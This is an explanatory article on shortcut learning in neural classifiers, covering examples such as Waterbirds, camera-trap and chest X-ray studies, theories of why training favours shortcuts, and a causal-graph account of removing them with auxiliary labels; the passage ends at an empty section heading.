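# Shortcut learning in neural classifiers, and auxiliary labels as a way to remove it

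## What a shortcut is, and what happens when it stops working

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning system relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer. The system gives right answers during development, but starts to give wrong ones when that thing no longer accompanies the right answer. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program that detects grass will find most of the cows but miss one standing on a beach. Researchers have documented the same failure in wildlife monitoring and chest X-ray interpretation. One way to remove a shortcut is to label it in the training data. In the cow example, this means noting whether each photograph shows grass, then using those labels to train a program that doesn't depend on grass. Whether this works depends on what causes what in the data.

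### Classifiers, and how developers test them

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one of a fixed set of labels, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Developers collect examples with the correct labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make its average error on those examples as small as possible. This is ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which work in stages. The early stages turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last stage, which is usually simple, turns the representation into a label. The last stage cannot use anything that the representation leaves out, so some remedies for shortcuts act on the representation.

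A large network can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them means little. Developers therefore set some of the data aside at random before training and measure accuracy on that part, which is called held-out accuracy. A high held-out accuracy means that the classifier has done more than memorise. But because the split is random, the held-out examples follow the same statistical pattern as the training examples, so held-out accuracy does not show what will happen when the pattern changes. A difference between the training data and the data a classifier is used on is called a distribution shift, and a new hospital or a new camera is enough to produce one.

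A shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the label in training but whose relationship to the label changes when the classifier is used. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the stars from the moons in training, and nothing in the images showed that shape was the intended feature.

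Shortcut learning has other names. Many papers use the term "spurious correlation", which strictly means the association in the data, not the classifier's use of it. Another name, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to cues unrelated to arithmetic. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities that use these names pursue the same goal but mostly cite only their own members.

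An auxiliary label, written V, is an extra label that records the factor behind a possible shortcut, such as the type of background, the patient's sex, or the hospital. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) note in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that such labels often come with the training data as metadata but are often missing once the classifier is in use. V can therefore guide training, but the classifier has to make predictions without it. It should rely on the label-relevant content, written X\*, which is the part of the input that reflects the true label, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird.

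### A thousand birds

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs of birds, divided as follows. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 450 | 50 |
| Landbird | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a rule uses only the background and labels a photograph "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 photographs, or 90%. The same rule is right 50% of the time on photographs where background and bird are unrelated. It is right 10% of the time where the association is reversed, so that nine in ten waterbirds are on land and nine in ten landbirds are on water.

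An ordinary held-out set won't reveal this problem. If the developers set aside 200 of the photographs at random, about 180 of them will again show a bird on its usual background, and the rule will again score about 90%. Held-out scores can even lead developers to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose a second classifier uses only the bird and, because birds are hard to tell apart, gets 85% right on any background. It would score lower than the background rule on the held-out photographs, even though it would keep working if the backgrounds changed.

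| Accuracy | Training and held-out data | Background unrelated to bird | Association flipped | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Reads only the bird | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The last column gives worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A group is all the examples that share the same label and auxiliary label. The collection has four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land. The background rule misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even though its average accuracy is high. Computing worst-group accuracy requires the value of V for each test photograph, so the auxiliary label is useful for detecting a shortcut as well as removing one.

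Medical studies usually report a different measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. If the background rule scores water as 1 and land as 0, a random waterbird from the collection scores higher than a random landbird 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and ties 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. It drops to 0.50 when the background is unrelated to the bird and to 0.10 when the association flips. The AUROC is an average over pairs, so, like average accuracy, it doesn't reveal the shortcut on data that share the training association.

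In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a real dataset this way by combining bird photographs from one public collection with backgrounds from another. The dataset, called Waterbirds, has become a standard test. According to *ExMap* (2024), seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds; the water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

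After ordinary training, a standard network classified all of those training images correctly, including the 56 rare ones. On new images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group, where random guessing would give 50%. The network had evidently fitted the rare images without learning much that carried over to similar ones. In the usual version of Waterbirds, about 95% of the training birds match their background. *AIM* (2025) also uses a harder version in which all of them do, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does.

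### Wildlife cameras and chest X-rays

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but a classifier can also do much worse on real photographs from new places. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied 57,868 images from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by movement or heat, in the American Southwest. The background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera, and each site has its own mix of species, so the background helps predict which animal is there. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken on other days at those sites and on images from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so that probably doesn't explain the gap.

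Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rate to 8.14% at the training sites and 19.56% at new sites, so the network still made more than twice as many errors at new sites. Adding more pictures from the same sites helped only a little. The network was right 80.6% of the time at new sites when trained on a quarter of the cropped images, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from site to site, and a cropped picture still contains some background. The experiment therefore shows that the network depended on something specific to the training sites, but doesn't identify what. Researchers still test wildlife classifiers on these images, as *WildIng* (2026) does.

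The evidence from pneumonia detection is more direct because investigators could vary the association itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

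Much of the network's 0.931 may have come from recognising the hospital rather than from examining the lungs. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the same test. When the two hospitals were tested separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A separate network identified the source hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also indicated the source.

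Zech and colleagues then assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the rate of pneumonia at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on held-out images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, strengthening the association between hospital and pneumonia improved results only on images from the training hospitals, as expected of a shortcut. In the original, unadjusted data, the shortcut mostly inflated the performance estimate. The network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than the networks trained on one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

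A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several research groups trained detectors on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another, so that the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, replicated this design with 408 radiographs gathered from publications and websites as the positive source and 112,120 from an NIH archive as the negative one. Their network's AUROC was 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance (0.5). When they trained on the Spanish images instead, the AUROC fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70, although they had expected less trouble because the positives and negatives came from one region.

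DeGrave and colleagues altered the images to find out what the network was using. Radiographs carry small markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of marker differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers in one pair of images, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image went from about one in a million to about even, a far larger change than swapping random patches of the same size normally produced. This result comes from a single pair, but it agrees with maps of the regions that most influenced the network's output, which often highlighted the markers and the image edges.

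They also found a reason to be cautious about results from a second hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex about as well in images from new hospitals as in familiar ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a stand-in for the disease and still do well at the second. Testing elsewhere reveals a shortcut only if its link to the label is different there. As for harm to patients, DeGrave thought that clinical use of such detectors was rare or nonexistent, according to an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

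Classifiers trained more recently still take shortcuts. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, examined two common kinds of network, a convolutional one (ResNet) and a transformer (ViT), on five datasets: celebrity faces, chest X-rays, Waterbirds, tissue slides and skin lesions. For each, they trained two more networks, one to predict the auxiliary label and one to predict the main label from data in which the two labels were roughly balanced. They then mapped the image regions each network relied on. They inferred a shortcut where the network under study and the auxiliary-label network relied on the same regions beyond what the balanced network could account for. They found recurring shortcut patterns in all five datasets and with both kinds of network, often several within one dataset. Overlapping maps are indirect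 evidence, so they also damped the shortcut regions in the trained networks and strengthened the task-relevant ones, which generally narrowed the performance gaps between subgroups.

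## Why training favours the shortcut

A network can come to rely on a shortcut in two situations. In the first, the shortcut adds information that the content lacks. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a bird is a duck or a crow, the background helps, and even a perfect learner would use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which relying on the shortcut can improve results on data that resemble the training data.

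In the second situation, the content alone determines the label. For example, in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that researchers often use as a test, the task is to decide whether a person is blond. Most of the blond people in the collection are women, but hair determines the label regardless of sex. A classifier that used only the hair could reach zero loss, so using the person's sex as well could not improve it. Ordinary training still tends to produce networks that use both hair and sex.

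Training favours the shortcut partly because many different classifiers can fit the same training data perfectly, which researchers call underspecification. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that even when one feature separates the classes perfectly, many other boundaries do too. A network can fit the data by using a shortcut that is right 90% of the time and memorising the remaining examples. Which solution it learns depends on the built-in tendencies of the training procedure, called its inductive bias.

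### The first steps of training

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how training can favour a shortcut. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score s, and outputs the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of s. If the true label is y, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). The product ys, called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right, and its absolute value grows with the classifier's confidence.

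Suppose the content feature is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The shortcut feature is +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the examples (the majority) but not in the other 10% (the minority). Training starts with both weights at zero. At that point, the negative gradient for each weight is the average of 0.5 × label × feature value over all examples. This is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the content weight and 0.5 × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.0 for the shortcut weight. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.1.

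| | Content | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the input | ±1 | ±5 |
| Matches the label | 100% | 90% |
| First gradient | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Weight after one step | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The shortcut now contributes 20 times as much to the score as the content does. Every minority example has a margin of 0.05 − 1.0 = −0.95, so the classifier gets it wrong even though the content feature is never wrong. The shortcut dominates because of its larger scale. If it were ±1 like the content, the first gradients would be 0.5 for the content and 0.4 for the shortcut, and the classifier would get the minority examples right.

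With more training, this classifier eventually gets the minority examples right. The content's contribution keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps t, while the shortcut's contribution approaches a constant of about 1.1 (half of ln 9), where the majority and minority examples' gradients on its weight cancel. The shortcut's contribution relative to the content's therefore shrinks only as 1/ln t.

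Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved this rate for a wider class of tasks and showed that the fading is slower when the shortcut is more reliable. They call the cause a statistical skew. To isolate it in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one whose shortcut agreed with the label and one whose shortcut contradicted it. They duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundaries separate the data, so they should not affect where training eventually ends. But networks trained on the duplicated set depended more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs with a coloured line added.

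### Simple and easily extracted features

Networks can also favour a shortcut because it is simpler than the content. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. They built images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The four standard image networks they trained all relied on the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs among the images had no effect on the networks' scores, while shuffling the digits scrambled them. Yet one of the networks, when trained only on the photographs, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

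In another experiment, they combined a simple feature that was right 95% of the time with many complex features that were always right. Their networks scored about 95%, but shuffling the simple feature reduced this to 50%. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Networks can therefore learn a simple feature instead of more accurate ones, even when this lowers their accuracy on data like the training data. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples removed this bias. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph in the digit-and-photograph images, so the earlier result for those images may not hold for every network.

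*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimise the combined length of a description of the rule and a description of the labels given the rule. A more complex rule is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. For example, correcting the errors of a shortcut that is right 90% of the time takes about 0.47 bits per example. If a perfect content rule took 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it would give the shorter total after about 21,000 examples. The theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks did so in the paper's partly synthetic benchmark. It also accounts for the digit-and-photograph images, in which the digit always gives the correct label,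 so using the photograph could not shorten the description of the labels.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it gives the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one synthetic dataset, the content gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Some use of the shortcut was justified because the content was imperfect, so they measured how much more a model relied on it than the statistically best classifier would. This excess was clear in networks with non-linear layers and increased with depth, but was small in linear models.

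They also derived an approximate formula for wide two-layer networks that use the ReLU, a common non-linear function. According to this formula, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of signal strength and class separation. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a separation of 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore needs only about 1.24 times the signal strength of the other for the output to be more sensitive to it.

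In images, a feature can be more available when it belongs to a larger object. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and found that a standard network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds improved when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. This may help explain why networks often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

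### How an early lead lasts

The shortcut's early lead might be only temporary. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes the start of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive content later. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) attributes this failure to the standard classification loss, cross-entropy, which produces a smaller gradient for an example the more confidently the classifier gets it right. Once the classifier can use the shortcut to get most examples confidently right, little gradient remains for learning anything else. In the worked example, the content's gradient starts to shrink almost immediately, from 0.5 on the first step to 0.31 on the second.

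Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens between two coupled features in very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training. They also trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network ignored one of the two dimensions. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting did not correct this.

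Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores so that no feature can drive the loss to zero by itself. On CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training data, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Much of that gain may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. When Puli and colleagues later tuned ordinary training for worst-group accuracy on the same task, it reached 72.8%, compared with 81.4% for spectral decoupling.

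*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the whole process mathematically without treating the network as linear. In its task, the label depends on whether two inputs of ±1 agree, so neither predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in a majority of examples. The paper proves that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. The large margins on the majority then slow further learning, and the content stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority, where the shortcut is wrong, even with enough data to learn the content if the shortcut were absent.

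That proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the content too, although it keeps the shortcut. Starvation may therefore be long but temporary in some datasets and permanent in others.

### Large margins and memorised exceptions

The end point of training can favour the shortcut too. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, long training with cross-entropy brings it towards the max-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This solution ignores the shortcut in the worked example, but often uses it in more realistic data because doing so keeps the weights small.

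Nagarajan and colleagues found one reason, which they call geometric skew. On handwritten digits and small photographs, a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples using the content alone. Separating only the minority, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, takes much smaller weights. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for the majority and a little content for the minority. They proved that the shortcut's weight is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the size of the content weights needed for the minority alone divided by the size needed for all the data. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing a shortcut of ±1 then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which turns a correct answer with a margin of 1 into an error. If r is 1, a matching upper bound reduces the weight to zero.

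Puli and colleagues show that noise can have a similar effect. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a content feature of ±1 that was always right, a shortcut of ±10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The classifier got every training example right. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right, and it was still worse than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

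Training favours the shortcut because it needs smaller weights. A margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the content but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut gets the minority wrong, but the classifier can correct those examples using their noise, which is nearly unique to each example when there are many noise features. With d noise features, weights matched to the minority's noise raise the minority's margins in proportion to d and change the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. This correction only memorises the training examples, so it doesn't help with new minority examples.

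If large margins are the problem, a loss that stops rewarding them should help. Puli and colleagues proved that a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the content in this task, provided there are more examples than features. They then tested four losses that discourage margins beyond a certain size, including spectral decoupling. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These figures come from only two runs per method, and the researchers used group labels to choose the settings. When they chose settings without group labels, ordinary training reached 57.5% on CelebA, and the four losses reached between 70.3% and 76.7%.

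A larger network can memorise exceptions more easily. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a network well beyond the size that fits its training data perfectly can increase its error on minority groups while reducing its average error. The effect depended on how far the majority outnumbered the minority and on the signal-to-noise ratio of the shortcut. They analysed a linear case and traced the harm to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, where the shortcut fails. Discarding some of the majority examples reduced the minority error, but giving the minority more weight did not, since weights can lose their effect once a network fits every example.

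### Where the explanations disagree

In all these accounts, a shortcut is an easy way to fit most of the training data, which leaves little pressure to learn the content properly. The accounts differ on what makes it easy. A shortcut can be simpler than the content, but it does not have to be. In the examples of Nagarajan and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues, a straight boundary suffices for either feature, yet the classifier still relies on the shortcut. Scale, noise or an uneven mix of examples can also make a shortcut easy to use.

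The findings on margins appear to conflict. Shah and colleagues found that networks used the simplest feature even though this left the boundary very close to the examples, whereas Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to a tendency to make margins large. Part of the conflict comes from measuring margins in different places. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the theory of large margins in networks concerns the internal representation. A boundary can be far from the examples in that representation but so close in the input that a small change to the pixels moves an example across it.

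Researchers also disagree about whether controlling margins is enough. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks whose training examples form clusters, the largest of which share the shortcut. They proved that a very strong penalty on output scores leads to the same boundary as training with squared error, which does not tend to enlarge margins. That boundary still leans towards the shortcut when the examples within each cluster vary enough. Large margins are therefore not the only cause of shortcut use, so penalising them should reduce it but not always remove it.

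Variation within clusters may also explain why two studies disagree about linear models. Hermann and colleagues found them nearly free of bias, while Puli and colleagues found one that did worse than chance. Hermann and colleagues' theory assumes that examples of the same class vary little, and their synthetic data had no separate noise features for a classifier to memorise, whereas Puli and colleagues' data had 298 such features.

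The effect of model size also depends on the setting. Puli and colleagues proved that shortcut learning can occur with fewer weights than training examples, so it doesn't require an oversized network. They also note that in the linear setting studied by Sagawa and colleagues, the shortcut carries information that the content lacks. Even a perfect learner would use the shortcut in that setting, so the Sagawa analysis can't by itself explain a failure on clear photographs of blond men.

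### Changing the training objective

Most of these explanations depend on the fact that ordinary training only requires the network to predict the label, so it can stop learning once it has found any way to do so. A generative classifier instead learns what inputs with each label look like, then assigns a new input to the label under which that input is most probable. If it captured only the background, it would model the birds badly, so training would continue to reward learning about them.

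Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using group labels. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, and for text they used models that predict one word or word fragment at a time. The table gives their results for three benchmarks. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the classifier labels as toxic or not, and mentions of certain demographic groups can act as a shortcut.

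| | Average, ordinary | Average, generative | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative models also did better on the other two benchmarks, which use satellite images and tissue slides from a new hospital. The large gain on Waterbirds is partly due to a weak baseline, probably because the networks had no earlier training on other images. On CelebA, ordinary training with the two classes balanced reached 68.9% accuracy in the worst group, almost as high as the generative model.

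A more controlled comparison on CivilComments supports the view that the training objective itself matters. Li and colleagues trained networks of the same design and size on three objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the network predicted the label from the text and 35.4% when it predicted both the text and the label. It rose to 61.4% when the network predicted the text from the label, although average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. The gradients also fit the starvation account. In the ordinary classifier, the majority group's gradient soon vanished and the minority group's later decayed. In the generative classifier, which predicted the text from the label, both stayed at similar levels and rose slightly.

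Generative training doesn't always work better. In synthetic data with a content feature that varied little within each class, a linear generative classifier barely used the shortcut, while logistic regression relied on it. When Li and colleagues made the content feature four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers also take a lot of computation to run, because the model has to evaluate each input once for every possible label, and a diffusion model needs many passes for each evaluation. Li and colleagues describe the amount currently needed as impractically high.

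## The causal model of a shortcut

A method for removing shortcuts needs a definition of what the classifier should do instead. The training procedure has only pixels and labels to work with, so it can't use an instruction like "look at the bird." Makar and colleagues define the goal with a causal graph, which is a diagram of what causes what. Their assumptions determine a single ideal predictor and how a perfect learner trained on biased data would differ from it.

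### Causal graphs

One thing causes another if altering the first would change the second. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) traces this definition to Hume. Association alone does not meet it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with the human birth rate. A program might predict births quite well from stork counts, but bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate.

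A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The causal Markov assumption links the graph to data. Under this assumption, once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. Suppose rain makes cars skid only by making the road wet. Rain and skidding are associated overall, but if a road is already known to be wet, learning whether rain or a burst pipe wetted it doesn't help predict skids.

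Two variables can also be associated even if neither causes the other. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this happens. One is a common cause. If book reviews tend to be more positive than clothing reviews and get more "helpful" votes, then positive reviews will tend to have more votes, even if readers don't care about tone. The other is selection. Suppose a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts quality within the collection, even if it doesn't among films in general. Graphs usually show both kinds of association as a dashed line with an arrowhead at each end.

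The same data usually fit more than one causal graph. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that with only two variables, tests of independence cannot determine which one is the cause. Investigators therefore assume a graph based on what they know about how the data arose.

### The graph and its assumptions

The graph of Makar and colleagues has four variables: the label Y, the auxiliary label V, the input X and the label-relevant content X\*. Y and V each have two values. The arrows are Y → X\* → X and V → X, and a dashed line joins Y and V. In the bird example, the kind of bird (Y) determines how the bird looks (X\*), and the bird's looks and the background (V) determine the photograph (X). The dashed line represents whatever made waterbirds more common on water in the collection.

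The arrows make this anti-causal prediction, because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between causal and anti-causal prediction, use handwritten digits as an example. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the movement that produces the image. The graph doesn't cover tasks in which the input causes the label, such as predicting readers' votes on a review from its text. It also has no arrow between Y and V or from V to X\*, so changing the background would not change the kind of bird or its appearance.

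A further assumption is that X\* can be recovered from X, meaning that X\* = e(X) for some function e, which doesn't have to be known. The label may still be uncertain. For example, a blurred bird may be fully separable from its background but hard to identify. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, consider the assumption plausible for pneumonia on chest X-rays with the patient's sex as V, since the disease looks much the same in men and women. They consider it implausible for heart conditions on electrocardiograms with age as V, because the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

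Makar and colleagues also assume overlap, which means that every combination of label and auxiliary label that may occur in use also occurs in training. Investigators can check this by counting the examples in each group. The invented collection of 1,000 birds satisfies the assumption, with 50 photographs in each of its rare groups. The assumption fails in the harder version of Waterbirds, where every training bird matches its background, and in the COVID-19 datasets whose positive and negative images came from different sources.

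Finally, the share of each label stays fixed. Veitch and colleagues also impose this restriction, because a change in the label shares can alter a classifier's average loss even when the classifier uses no shortcut. Suppose a classifier that uses only the bird gets 90% of waterbirds and 80% of landbirds right. Its accuracy is 85% when half the birds are waterbirds and 88% when four in five are. Makar and D'Amour note that reweighting the loss could remove this restriction but would require more notation.

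### What may change between training and use

The graph lets the probability of an example be written as a product of four factors:

P(Y) × P(V | Y) × P(X\* | Y) × P(X | X\*, V)

In the bird example, the four factors are how common each kind of bird is, how often each kind appears on each background, how each kind looks, and how a bird and a background combine into a photograph. Makar and colleagues consider the family of all distributions that share the first, third and fourth factors with the training data. Only the second, P(V | Y), may differ, and it may take any value. In the invented collection, 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds are on water. Another member of the family has 10% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds on water, and another has 90% of both.

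Holding the other factors fixed is reasonable if they describe stable processes. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect generally contains no information about how often the cause occurs, so one can change without the other. For example, a camera records a duck on a lawn the same way whether such scenes are rare or common.

A predictor is risk-invariant if its expected loss, or risk, is the same for every distribution in the family. Makar and D'Amour show what this involves by splitting the risk into groups. If R(v, y) is the average loss on examples with auxiliary label v and label y, the total risk is

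Σ P(y) × [P(V=0 | y) × R(0, y) + P(V=1 | y) × R(1, y)]

where the sum runs over both labels. Photographs within a group are alike throughout the family, so each R(v, y) is constant and only the weights P(V | y) change. The risk therefore stays the same exactly when, for each label, the average loss is equal on both backgrounds. The rule that uses only the background fails this condition, so its risk changes with the association.

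The goal is the risk-invariant predictor with the lowest risk. Risk invariance alone is not enough, because a useless predictor can have it. For example, a predictor that gives every photograph a 50% chance of showing a waterbird has a logistic loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every distribution.

One member of the family, the unconfounded distribution P°, makes that predictor easy to identify. Under P°, the label and the auxiliary label are independent. P° keeps the overall share of each background but makes that share the same for both kinds of bird, so a collection of 1,000 birds would have 250 in each group. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the same construction in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, where they call it the "nuisance-randomized distribution". In their example, cows and penguins are equally likely to appear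 on grass or snow.

### Why the best predictor uses only the content

Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor under P° uses only X\* and is also the best risk-invariant predictor for the whole family. With logistic loss, the best predictor for any distribution outputs the true probability of the label given the input, P(Y=1 | X). The proof derives this probability under P° and then shows that it predicts equally well under every other distribution in the family.

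Under P° the dashed line disappears, so the label is connected to the photograph only through X\*. Given the bird's appearance, the rest of the photograph carries no information about the kind of bird, because it reflects only the background and chance. So P°(Y=1 | X) = P°(Y=1 | X\*). This step also requires X\* to be recoverable from the photograph, since otherwise a classifier given only the photograph could not compute the right-hand side.

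Puli and colleagues show that the argument fails when a feature mixes the label and V, for instance when its value is the label minus V plus noise. Knowing V would then help interpret the feature, and the best predictor under P° can rely on a relationship that changes across the family.

A predictor that uses only X\* has the same risk on every distribution in the family. Its risk depends only on the joint distribution of X\* and Y, which is P(Y) × P(X\* | Y), and every distribution in the family shares both factors.

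No risk-invariant predictor is better than P(Y=1 | X\*), the probability of the label given the content alone. A better one would have a lower risk on every distribution, including P°, but P(Y=1 | X\*) already has the lowest risk of any predictor under P°. It is therefore the ideal predictor.

The same reasoning shows that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk across the family than the ideal predictor. The ideal predictor's risk is the same throughout the family, and any other predictor has at least that much risk under P°. Veitch and colleagues prove a related result for a wider set of graphs. Their result requires overlap and a purely spurious association, which is one that comes only from a common cause or from selection. Once that common cause or selection is accounted for, features influenced by V add nothing about the label.

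These results describe the best possible predictor, which a network trained on a limited number of photographs may not find. Makar and colleagues tested the idea by pasting gulls and warblers onto water and land backgrounds chosen independently of the bird, so that the training data followed P°. All the networks they trained on these images, including those with ordinary training, stayed accurate when the association between bird and background changed in the test images.

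### What a perfect learner does with biased data

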